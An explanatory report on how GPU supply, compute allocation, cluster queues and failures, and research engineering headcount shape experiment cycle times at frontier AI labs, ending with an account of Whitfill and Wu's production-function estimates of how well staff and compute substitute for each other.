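# How GPU Access and Research Engineering Headcount Affect the Speed of Research in Frontier AI Labs

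## What research velocity and compute per researcher mean

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Their staff cannot reliably predict which changes to a model's design, data or training will improve it, so they run experiments, which take both staff time and time on specialised chips. Suppose two labs each employ 500 equally good researchers and engineers, but one has 100,000 chips and the other has 10,000. The lab with more chips might learn ten times faster if a shortage of chips is all that holds the work back, or hardly any faster if the other lab's staff can already test every idea worth testing.

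Research velocity is how fast a lab turns ideas into tested results and better models. Compute is computing power. Quantifying the larger lab's advantage takes some care, because many of a lab's employees never design experiments and many of its chips are never used to run them.

### GPUs, GPU-hours and H100-equivalents

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. It was designed for computer graphics, but the same parallel arithmetic suits AI models. People in the industry often use "GPU" for any AI chip, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The usual measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) it performs per second. Chips are faster when the numbers are less precise. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that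 tracks the AI industry, gives the rough rule that halving the number of bits used for each number doubles the speed.

A cluster is a large collection of such chips on one continuous campus. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) distinguishes clusters that have high-bandwidth links between the chips from those that don't. The links matter for big training runs, which split one model's calculations across thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, while small experiments can run side by side on separate machines.

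A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour, so 1,000 GPUs running for a day make 24,000 GPU-hours. It measures time on the chip, and the amount of calculation done in that time varies a good deal. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a conversion that comes down to this:

GPU-hours = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

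Utilisation here means the share of the chip's peak speed that goes to useful work. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at those rates one H100 performs about 0.5 to 1.2 billion billion useful operations an hour.

Counting physical chips is also misleading, because chips keep improving. According to Epoch AI, performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. To add up a mixed fleet, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiplying the result by the number of chips. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents,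 and Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about 0.66. Two clusters of 100,000 chips each could therefore differ almost fourfold in computing power.

H100-equivalents are based on a chip's specification sheet and on one kind of arithmetic, but running a trained model also depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore compares chips on those features as well as on FLOP/s. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the capacity of AI chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while their 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are a fair guide for experiments that consist mostly of training, but a poorer one for experiments in which models generate a lot of text.

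### What a lab does with its compute

Labs use compute for research, final training runs, and inference. Research compute goes to experiments and other exploratory work. Final training runs produce the models that the lab releases. Inference compute runs trained models, for customers or inside the lab. "R&D compute" covers research and final training runs together.

Final training runs took only a minority of R&D compute spending at the three companies Denain and Wu examined. Before a final run begins, they explain, a lab has already spent compute on experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and training models it never releases.

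Estimates of research compute depend heavily on where one draws the line between research and training. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, rely on a press report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training compute as on research compute in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year. Both figures can be right if most of the training compute went into models or versions that OpenAI never released. Such training is exploratory work, however a company classifies it in its accounts. The line between research and inference is also unclear, since a model that generates synthetic data or an AI agent that writes code for an experiment uses inference for research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, think that automating research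 could shift more of a lab's compute towards such internal inference.

A total GPU count therefore overstates what researchers can use, severely so at a large technology company such as Google. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were running, because chips take weeks or months to install after delivery. Google rents many of those to cloud customers and needs others for its own products; Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions recommender systems, the models that choose what to show each user. That leaves an estimated 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, with a 90 percent interval from 1.0 to 2.6 million. This figure still includes the chips that answer users of Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models. Alphabet's accounts offer weak evidence that R&D had about one million, a fifth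 of what the company owned, and that share also covers final training runs.

OpenAI has no such parent company, but it has many users to serve. Epoch AI attributes to R&D about 900,000 of the roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI rented at the end of 2025. Counting chips by owner can also understate a lab's compute. Since May 2026 Anthropic has rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceX owns, so a list of chips by owner credits them to the wrong lab.

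The chips available to researchers also don't work all the time. Denain and Wu point to waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging during experiments, whereas engineers tune a final training run to keep the hardware busy. The same number of GPU-hours therefore usually yields less computation in research than in a final run.

### Who counts as a researcher

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The design stage includes writing and debugging code and collecting data. Running an experiment may only require starting a program, but at large scale someone has to spread the work across many machines and watch for signs of failure.

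Research scientists mainly choose the questions and interpret the results, the first and last of these stages. Research engineers build the software and data needed to turn an idea into a working experiment, and they keep large runs going. The titles are used loosely, and many people do both jobs. Compute per researcher should count both groups, since they draw on the same pool of chips.

The researcher count should exclude salespeople, lawyers and office managers, but published headcounts usually include them. Whitfill and Wu had to use figures from PitchBook, a commercial database, which do not separate research and engineering staff from operations and product staff. Their statistical estimates can still be valid if the mix at each lab stays constant over time, as they assume. That assumption does not help when comparing labs on a given date, because a company with a large business to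 run will employ many more people who don't work on experiments.

Headcounts also leave out AI agents, programs that carry out research tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday as of November 2026, according to a figure cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026).

### Compute per researcher

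With these terms in place the ratio is simple:

compute per researcher = research compute ÷ research and engineering staff who share it

Suppose the two labs from the beginning use only H100s. The larger lab uses 50,000 of its 100,000 GPUs to serve customers and reserves another 10,000 for final training runs. Its 500 researchers and engineers share the remaining 40,000, or 80 each. The smaller lab has no product and reserves 2,000 of its 10,000 GPUs for final runs, which leaves 8,000 for its own 500 researchers and engineers, or 16 each. The larger lab therefore has ten times as many GPUs but five times as much compute per researcher.

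Using only the published totals gives yet another answer. If the larger lab has 2,000 employees and the smaller one 600, dividing all GPUs by all employees gives 50 GPUs per person at the larger lab and about 17 at the smaller, a threefold gap. Both totals are too big, since they count more than research GPUs and research staff. The two errors partly cancel, but they may not cancel equally at both labs.

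Over a 30-day month, 80 GPUs provide 57,600 GPU-hours, enough for one three-day experiment on 800 GPUs. To run the same experiment, a researcher at the smaller lab must save five months of their GPU allocation or persuade four colleagues to give up theirs for a month.

Compute per researcher is an average, and labs do not divide GPUs equally. Chan and colleagues suggest individual compute budgets as one way to estimate how researchers' performance varies, which makes sense only if managers give more compute to the people they rate highly. The ratio also rises when a lab dismisses half its researchers, even though the lab gains no capacity. It shows how well supplied the researchers are, but we also need to know the lab's total research compute to judge how much research it can attempt.

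Companies have begun to advertise compute per researcher without defining it. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that its AI lab would have "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Epoch AI could not derive the lab's total compute from this claim because it was unclear whom Meta counted as a researcher and whether the compute included final training runs and inference.

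### Measures of research velocity

Model releases are the easiest measure of research velocity for outsiders to count, but also the weakest. A lab may hold back a finished model for commercial or safety reasons, or abandon it. Meta, for example, trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s, its largest disclosed run of 2025, and never released it. A new model may also be better mainly because the lab used more compute in the final run, in which case outsiders can infer little from the improvement about the research that came before.

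The number of experiments completed is closer to the daily work, but experiments differ enormously in size. One three-day run on 800 GPUs uses 57,600 GPU-hours, the same as a hundred three-day runs on eight GPUs each. By a simple count, a month with the hundred small runs would be a hundred times as productive as a month with the one large run. Researchers might well learn more from the small runs if the results carry over to large models. Where they do not, the lab needs what Whitfill and Wu call near-frontier experiments, which are large enough relative to the biggest current models for researchers to trust the result at that scale. These experiments must grow as the models do, so a lab whose compute per researcher stays constant can run fewer of them each year.

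Cycle time is the time from having an idea to getting a result that can inform the next one. It matters most when each experiment depends on the outcome of the last, because researchers then can't speed up by running experiments in parallel. But it doesn't account for how many experiments run at once. The larger lab in the example might use its extra GPUs to run five times as many experiments of the same length, and its cycle time would stay the same. Staff can also shorten cycle time by running tests too small to be reliable.

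Gains in algorithmic efficiency are the closest measure of how fast a lab is learning. Chan and colleagues define them as the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a lab can match last year's benchmark score with half the compute, its efficiency has doubled. Whitfill and Wu likewise treat better algorithms as the output of research, with staff and research compute as the inputs. Efficiency gains are a better measure than the number of experiments, which includes work that led nowhere, or the number of releases, which doesn't separate better methods from bigger training runs.

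It is harder to obtain, though, because somebody has to compare models trained or run on different compute budgets, and may have to train new ones. The method also has no baseline for an ability that no earlier model had at any compute budget. For a lab behind the frontier, it counts other people's discoveries along with the lab's own. Denain and Wu describe how followers pick up methods from publications and rumours, or train on the output of stronger models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, a Chinese developer, of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for such training. A lab that learns this way can show a large gain in efficiency after running relatively few experiments of its own.

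## How GPUs and staff set the length of an experiment cycle

Research at a frontier lab moves in cycles. Someone has an idea, writes code to test it, waits for free GPUs, waits for the experiment to run, and then analyses the result, which often suggests the next idea. More GPUs shorten some of these steps and more or faster engineers shorten others, so what a lab gains from either depends on how long each step takes.

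### From idea to result

Choosing an idea and designing a test for it take mostly staff time. Writing the code also takes mostly staff time, although debugging needs a few GPUs. A second engineer can help if the work can be divided, for example by preparing the data while the first changes the model, but many changes are too small to split. Faster engineers, including those who use AI coding agents, shorten this step even when the work can't be divided.

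More GPUs shorten the queue, at least until researchers respond by submitting more jobs. Hiring more researchers lengthens it. The run also gets shorter with more GPUs, as long as engineers can spread the calculation across them. Analysis is staff work again, apart from evaluations, in which the trained model answers test questions on GPUs. The length of a cycle is therefore roughly:

cycle time = staff time + time in the queue + (GPU-hours ÷ GPUs)

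Suppose an experiment needs 10,000 GPU-hours and two days of staff work. Assume for now that there is no queue and that the run splits perfectly across any number of GPUs.

| GPUs | Length of run | Whole cycle | Whole cycle if staff work ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.3 days | 10.3 days | 8.5 days |
| 500 | 20 hours | 2.8 days | 1.0 day |
| 5,000 | 2 hours | 2.1 days | 0.3 days |

Going from 50 GPUs to 500 saves seven and a half days, while going from 500 to 5,000 saves only 18 hours. The staff work takes two days however many GPUs a lab has, so adding GPUs to the original 50 can speed up the cycle at most fivefold. Making the staff ten times faster shortens the cycle by 17 percent with 50 GPUs, but by a factor of seven with 5,000. Faster engineers are therefore worth more to a lab that already has plenty of GPUs. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how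 easily one input can replace another.

A researcher with 50 GPUs and a single idea spends four days out of five waiting for the run to finish. Working on several ideas at once makes use of that time, provided the ideas are independent. With 250 GPUs in five groups of 50, one person could keep five experiments going and get a result about every two days, although each experiment would still take about ten days. With only 50 GPUs in total, the gain is much smaller. Preparing the second experiment while the first one runs keeps the GPUs busy and yields a result every 8.3 days instead of every 10.3.

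### How many experiments a lab can run

The number of GPUs also limits how many experiments the whole lab can complete. A thousand GPUs provide 8.76 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 876 experiments of this size. Each experiment takes two days of staff work, so all 876 take 1,752 days, which eight full-time people can cover in a year. With 1,000 GPUs, a lab with 80 researchers can't run more of these experiments than a lab with eight.

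Even 876 is too high in practice, because no cluster is in use all the time. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two Meta clusters, with 16,000 and 8,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs, that ran at 83 and 85 percent utilisation over 11 months. At 83 percent, the thousand GPUs would complete 727 experiments.

Beyond that point, extra staff can still help by choosing experiments better and stopping them sooner. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) tested the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 on choosing which of nine optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a model during training) a lab should adopt. Opus had four simulated H100s, which replayed the results of real training runs at their original speed. It ran all 50 available runs to the end and reached the right answer in 19 hours. Eight of the nine optimisers could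 be ruled out within half an hour. A careful engineer would have dropped them then and finished in four hours, a speedup equivalent to having almost five times as many GPUs.

The GPUs were busy for 93 percent of those 19 hours, so a manager looking only at utilisation would not have noticed the waste. Pakhomov and colleagues picked their tasks because this kind of waste persisted in them, so the example doesn't indicate how much a typical lab could save. They also cite an older study of a production cluster in which successful jobs used an average of 62 percent of their GPU time after coming within 0.1 percent of their best result. Some of that time was probably avoidable, but a researcher watching a run can't be sure it has stopped improving, and small differences sometimes matter.

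*SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that on a cluster used by a single language-model project, jobs that users cancelled took up most of the occupied GPU time, while jobs that failed took up only 0.3 percent. Users may have sensibly stopped some of the cancelled jobs early, and may have cancelled others because they were set up wrongly.

### Why queues grow so quickly

The cycle times above left out the queue. The simplest model of one treats the cluster as a single machine that runs one job at a time:

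average wait = average job length × load ÷ (1 − load)

Load is the share of time that the cluster is busy. In this model, an average of load ÷ (1 − load) jobs are ahead of a new one, including the job that is running, and each needs one more average job length to finish. The average wait is therefore one job length at 50 percent load, four at 80 percent, nine at 90 percent and 19 at 95 percent. If each job takes ten hours on 1,000 GPUs, as in the example, researchers wait 40 hours at 80 percent load and almost eight days at 95 percent.

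The wait grows so steeply because jobs arrive unevenly. GPU hours left unused in a quiet week can't be used later, and when many jobs arrive together, a cluster with only 5 percent spare capacity takes a long time to clear them.

The formula assumes that jobs arrive at random and independently of each other, that the cluster runs them in order of arrival, and that no one withdraws a job from the queue. It also assumes that job lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few long ones. If all jobs have the same length, the waits are half as long. Real clusters run many jobs side by side. Splitting the cluster into ten equal parts reduces the wait to 0.2 job lengths at 80 percent load and 1.7 at 95 percent. But each job takes ten times as long on a tenth of the GPUs, so the wait in hours only halves at 80 percent load and hardly changes at 95 percent.

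The assumption that jobs arrive at random is probably the least realistic, because a researcher who wants to compare 50 settings submits 50 jobs at once. *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026), an analysis of the French supercomputer Jean Zay, attributes most of the long waits there to such bursts. Real waits can therefore be longer than the formula predicts.

Jobs that need more GPUs tend to wait longer to start, because the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, has to free all of a job's GPUs at the same time. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019) reports that in one group's queue at Microsoft, a quarter of the jobs that needed more than four GPUs waited at least ten minutes, compared with a tenth of single-GPU jobs. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) reports a far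 larger difference on a 319-GPU cluster at Princeton University, which was monitored for ten days in 2024. The median wait there was almost two hours for one GPU and two days for several.

Yet the Princeton GPUs used only 29 percent of their computing capacity. Each job had exclusive use of its GPUs while it ran, and half of the jobs kept less than 5 percent of a GPU's processing units active on average. The load in the queue formula is the share of GPUs that jobs occupy, including GPUs they barely use. Only about a fifth of the run times that users requested were within a factor of two of the actual time, which made it hard for the scheduler to plan. Chemists and chemical engineers used most of the GPU time at Princeton, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about an AI lab. But any lab that gives each job exclusive use of its GPUs can have long queues even while its GPUs are poorly used.

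### Limits that more GPUs do not remove

Some jobs cannot be divided any further. One task in *ComputeWise* requires the results of 38 evaluations on eight GPUs. The evaluations need 53.3 GPU-hours in total, or 6.7 hours if the work were spread evenly. But one of them takes 8.1 hours on its single GPU, so even a thousand GPUs could not finish the set in less than 8.1 hours. Training has a similar limit because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced. Extra GPUs can share the work within a step, but they also have to exchange more data, and they cannot start a step until the previous one ends. The two-hour run on 5,000 GPUs in the table is therefore optimistic.

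Hardware failures reduce the time saved by running an experiment on more GPUs. Kokolis and colleagues found that on Meta's clusters, jobs on eight GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days before a failure, and jobs on 1,024 GPUs for 7.9 hours. Both work out to one failure for every 8,000 to 9,000 GPU-hours, so an experiment of 10,000 GPU-hours would have about one on average, whether it runs on 50 GPUs for 200 hours or on 5,000 GPUs for two hours. The larger jobs typically saved their progress every hour, so a failure would lose half an hour of work on average, plus the time to restart. That half hour is 0.25% of the 200-hour run but a quarter of the two-hour run.

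Kokolis and colleagues project that a job on 131,072 GPUs would have a failure every 14 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure in less than half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average.

Hardware faults cause only a minority of failed experiments, though. They stopped just 0.2 percent of jobs on the larger Meta cluster, although those jobs were big and accounted for 19 percent of GPU time. Another 24 percent of jobs ended because the program returned an error. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of work at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had 4,704 A100s for developing language models. About 40 percent of jobs there failed, most often because of mistakes in the code, and usually within minutes of starting. Such failures use few GPU-hours,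 but someone has to find the mistake and put the job back in the queue.

A failure causes a longer delay when nobody notices it. *GPUAlert* (2026) gives the example of a job that crashes and goes unreported for four hours, which also delays the decision that was to follow. Other faults are hard to trace even after engineers notice them. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one frozen job took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, and that it took over eight hours of testing to find some GPUs that were producing wrong numbers without raising an error.

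Data preparation and evaluation also add delays. An experiment on new training data can't begin until people have collected, cleaned and sometimes labelled the data. In an evaluation in Shanghai on a set of programming problems, loading the model and preparing the data took 30 percent of the time, and running the model's programs to check whether they worked took another 19 percent. The GPU sat idle during both steps, so a faster one would have shortened only the remaining half.

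Coordination also takes time, and probably takes more as a lab hires. Wan and colleagues counted the incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months and found that 17 percent of the incidents were deliberate restarts so that engineers could change the code or data. When a job fails just after such a change, the engineers first have to work out whether the new code or the hardware caused the failure. One team's failing job can also interrupt other teams' work. On one of Meta's clusters, a high-priority job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, preempting other jobs 548 times.

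### What infrastructure engineers add

Infrastructure engineers look after the machines, network and software that experiments run on. They can get more research out of the same GPUs by raising utilisation, which means both the share of time the GPUs do useful work and the share of their peak speed they reach.

The published gains in useful time are large. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a new cluster of about 2,000 AI chips whose engineers automated fault handling. Between March and July 2025, they cut the average time to recover from a failure from two and a half hours to ten minutes, and the longest uninterrupted run of the month grew from 24 hours to 80. Meta's engineers searched past records and found 40 machines that failed repeatedly, less than 2 percent of each cluster. Removing them cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14 percent to 4 percent. At ByteDance, a three-month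 training job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97 percent of its time on productive work.

ByteDance's engineers also kept improving the training code while the models trained. By the end, one run used 1.25 times as much of its GPUs' peak speed as it had at the start, and another used 1.58 times as much. On 9,600 GPUs, those gains are like adding 2,400 GPUs in the first case and about 5,600 in the second. Both runs started with what Wan and colleagues call a naive version of the code, so a lab with well-tuned software should expect smaller gains.

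These were big training runs, which companies already give the most attention, so small experiments may have more room for improvement. In *SAKURAONE*, large jobs kept their GPUs busy, while small jobs spent most of their time at under 20 percent utilisation. The Shanghai engineers sped up small jobs by loading each model once per machine instead of once per test, and by moving answer checking to CPUs. A set of 63 evaluations then finished 1.3 times faster on one machine and 1.8 times faster on four.

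Faster code also shortens the queue, by more than the speedup itself. In the cluster at 95 percent load, ten-hour jobs wait an average of 190 hours. If engineers make every job 1.25 times faster, each takes eight hours and the load falls to 76 percent. By the queue formula, the average wait drops to about 25 hours. Researchers will probably submit more jobs to fill the free time, in which case the lab gets more experiments instead of shorter waits.

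### Equal shares or a few big bets

How a lab divides its GPUs also changes the length of the cycle. Suppose 20 researchers share the 1,000 GPUs from the example. With equal quotas, each researcher has 50 GPUs, gets a result every 10.3 days and completes 35 experiments a year, for a lab total of about 707. If managers instead choose five ideas and give each the whole cluster in turn, a run takes ten hours. With good timing, each idea gets a result every 2.4 days, and the lab completes 755 experiments a year. The total is only about 7% higher, but each of the five ideas goes through 151 rounds of testing a year instead of 35, while the other 15 ideas are not tested.

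Concentrating GPUs makes sense when an idea needs many rounds of improvement and managers can tell which ideas are worth that effort. It is also the only practical way to run very large experiments. An experiment that needs a million GPU-hours would take more than two years on a 50-GPU quota, but only six weeks on the whole cluster.

David Luan, who worked at OpenAI before he led Google's work on language models, blames this problem for Google's failure to build GPT-3 first. In a 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he says researchers at Google Brain, then one of the company's AI research groups, used credits to buy time on chips in an internal market. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to convince 19 or 20 colleagues not to do any work. He thinks OpenAI won because it focused on a few big bets. His account fits the arithmetic, though he is only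 one participant and had been on the winning side.

OpenAI's central allocation of compute has caused conflict. Researchers apply to top executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), first published in the Financial Times. People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models were often refused credits or received too few to validate their research. Too small a grant may be worse than a refusal, because it uses up GPU-hours without settling the research question. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the report's suggestion that the company neglects long-term work. He said that foundational research still received most of the compute and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves.

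Concentration also makes the lab depend on a few people's judgement. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wanted more compute and staff to work on models that keep learning after training. People familiar with the dispute told the newspaper that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought the existing approach more promising, and Tworek left in January 2026. Nobody outside the company can say which of them was right, and OpenAI won't learn the answer from experiments that Tworek didn't have the compute to run.

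Even a team that has been promised compute may not get it. In 2023, OpenAI announced that a team working on the control of superintelligent AI would get 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team received far less through the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, describes a compute shortage that has lasted for years. He said in Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on their compute, and that "the most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation".

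Many clusters combine the two approaches. Meta gives each project a maximum quota and runs jobs in order of priority, and a higher-priority job can take GPUs from a lower-priority one that has already run for two hours. Shanghai AI Laboratory reserved most of its GPUs for training its main models, so these large jobs started quickly. The evaluation jobs, which developers used to check how the training was going, had to share the remaining GPUs, so they waited longest even though they were the shortest jobs and needed the fewest GPUs.

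## Economic models of staff and compute, fitted to lab data

In the example of the 1,000-GPU cluster, every experiment took two days of staff work and 10,000 GPU-hours. Real labs can trade staff time for GPU-hours, or the reverse. Staff can spend a week planning an experiment so that it needs fewer GPU-hours, or skip the planning and test every option at once. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives the output of any combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu wrote one for AI labs, with staff and research compute as the inputs and better algorithms as the output, and fitted it to a decade of data from four companies.

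### A formula for research progress

The formula has two parts. The first combines staff and compute into a single quantity, research effort:

research effort = [γ × compute^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × staff^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to staff, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between them. When σ is above 1, staff and compute are substitutes, so a lab can make up for a shortage of GPUs by hiring enough people. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the lab can achieve however much it has of the other. At exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the Cobb–Douglas function, compute^γ × staff^(1 − γ), replaces it. At 0, a lab needs staff and compute in fixed proportions, as with the 1,000-GPU cluster, on which 80 researchers could complete no more experiments than eight.

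Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula because σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs. Doubling both inputs always doubles research effort.

The second part turns research effort into progress:

yearly improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

Here A is the quality of the lab's algorithms so far, and θ (theta) is a constant that measures the lab's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, represents the penalty for working in parallel. Two teams working for one year usually achieve less than one team working for two years, because they duplicate some of the work and can't build on results that don't exist yet. If λ were 0.5, quadrupling research effort would only double the rate of improvement.

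The exponent φ (phi) describes how hard new ideas are to find. If φ is 1, the same effort yields the same percentage improvement every year, but if it is below 1, the percentage shrinks as the algorithms get better. With φ at 0.5, a lab whose algorithms have become four times as good gets half the percentage improvement from the same effort. Whitfill and Wu estimate only σ, so these values of λ and φ are illustrative.

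### What more staff would add

Suppose a lab starts from a balanced position, where one percent more staff helps as much as one percent more compute (γ is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1). If the lab then hires people but adds no GPUs, its research effort rises by these multiples:

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the staff | Ten times the staff | A hundred times the staff | Unlimited staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
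| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the staff raises research effort by 38 to 47 percent at every elasticity from 0.7 to 2.58. The exact value therefore matters little to a lab deciding whether to double its headcount, unless the elasticity is close to zero. It makes a considerable difference at ten times the staff and a very large one at a hundred times.

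Because the formula weights staff and compute equally, the same figures apply to a lab that buys GPUs and hires nobody. They also imply that a lab with the same staff as the balanced lab but a tenth of the research compute would have 46 percent of the balanced lab's research effort at an elasticity of 2.58, 32 percent at 1, 24 percent at 0.7 and 10 percent at 0.

The penalty for parallel work further reduces the gain from adding staff. With an elasticity of 1 and λ at 0.5, ten times the staff would speed up progress 1.8 times instead of 3.2 times. Lowering the elasticity from 1 to 0.7 causes a smaller loss.

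### Fitting the formula to four labs

Nobody can observe research effort directly, but a lab's purchases carry some information about it. Assume that each lab buys the cheapest mix of staff and compute that gives the research effort it wants. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, the lab will shift towards compute, and the size of the shift depends on how well compute can replace people. The formula then reduces to an equation for a straight line:

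ln(compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. At an elasticity of 0, the lab keeps the same compute per person, so its spending on compute halves relative to wages. At 1, it buys twice as much compute per person and splits its budget as before. At 2.58, it buys six times as much compute per person, and its spending on compute triples relative to wages.

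Whitfill and Wu collected data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. They count 27 firm-years, although the periods they list add up to 25. Headcounts come from PitchBook. The best wage data come from financial statements, which DeepMind published for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI for 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit. Whitfill and Wu divided the total staff costs in these statements by headcount to get the average wage. For the other labs and years, they estimated a research scientist's pay from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used what each lab's cloud provider charged to rent GPUs, converted into a price per operation. They had to guess which GPUs each lab used each year.

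Data on research compute was the hardest to find. Whitfill and Wu added up Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train each lab's notable models by year, repeating the previous year's total if a lab had released nothing major. They then assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, the ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

The regression compares each lab with itself over time, so lasting differences between labs don't affect the result. The estimated elasticity of substitution between staff and compute is 2.58, which would make them strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu report two standard errors, and the larger, 0.66, gives a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3.9.

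### Why counting experiments reverses the answer

Whitfill and Wu suspected that raw compute was the wrong input, because experiments may have to grow with the models to stay informative. In a second version of the formula they therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The factor x reflects how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If they can trust results from experiments a thousandth the size of the real training run, x is 1,000. As long as x stays constant over time, its value doesn't affect the estimate of σ.

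This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the standard error is 0.42, so the estimate is indistinguishable from zero and compatible with values up to about 0.7. Staff and near-frontier experiments therefore look like strong complements, which would mean that a lab gains little from hiring more people unless it also runs more of these experiments.

The two versions give different elasticities for the same history. Over the decade, labs spent more and more on compute relative to wages. Suppose that over some period the price of an operation halves, wages stay the same, the largest models come to need ten times as many operations, and the lab's spending on compute per employee rises fourfold. The lab now has eight times as much compute per employee at half the price, which implies an elasticity of 3. But a near-frontier experiment now costs five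 times as much, and the lab runs 20 percent fewer of them per employee, which implies an elasticity of only 0.14.

Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the first version. Adding the size of training runs to the regression lowered the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10, but the estimate should have stayed about the same if raw compute were the right input. This is good evidence that the first version leaves something out. It is weaker evidence for the second version, which could be wrong in some other way and which they think has worse data.

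### How far to trust the estimates

The most serious weakness of the second version is its assumed ratio of research to training compute. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments is the same at every lab in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

Under this assumption, training compute appears on both sides of the regression and cancels out, so only headcount can respond to prices. The estimate of −0.10 then means that, for a given amount of training compute, labs had 0.1 percent more staff when wages were 1 percent higher relative to the price of compute. If staff were easy to replace with compute, labs should have employed fewer people as they became more expensive. They didn't, perhaps because staff and experiments are complements, or perhaps just because investors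 were paying for every lab to grow as fast as it could.

The compute figures are also far too low. By this method, OpenAI's research compute in 2024 would have cost about $30 million to rent, but the company reportedly spent about $1 billion on it. Multiplying every compute figure by 30 would not change the estimate of σ, because in a regression on logarithms it changes only the constant. The estimate is biased only if the size of the error is related to prices. It may well be, because GPU prices fell throughout the decade while the error probably grew as labs trained more models that they never released.

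The headcounts have a similar problem because they include non-research staff. OpenAI went from a research nonprofit to a company with a mass-market product during the period, so its share of non-research staff almost certainly rose. If so, compute per researcher grew faster than it appears to in the data, and 2.58 is too low.

The data cover only four companies, which limits how well these results can be checked. DeepMind supplies 11 of the 27 firm-years, and its data alone give similar results (2.30 and −0.01) to the full sample. Using only the years from 2020 on lowers the first estimate to 1.49, with a standard error large enough to include 1. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, less than half its original value. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in all these checks, but an estimate below 1 implies that staff and compute are complements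 rather than substitutes. The practical difference is small, since at 0.89 and equal weights a lab with unlimited staff could still raise its research effort more than 300-fold.

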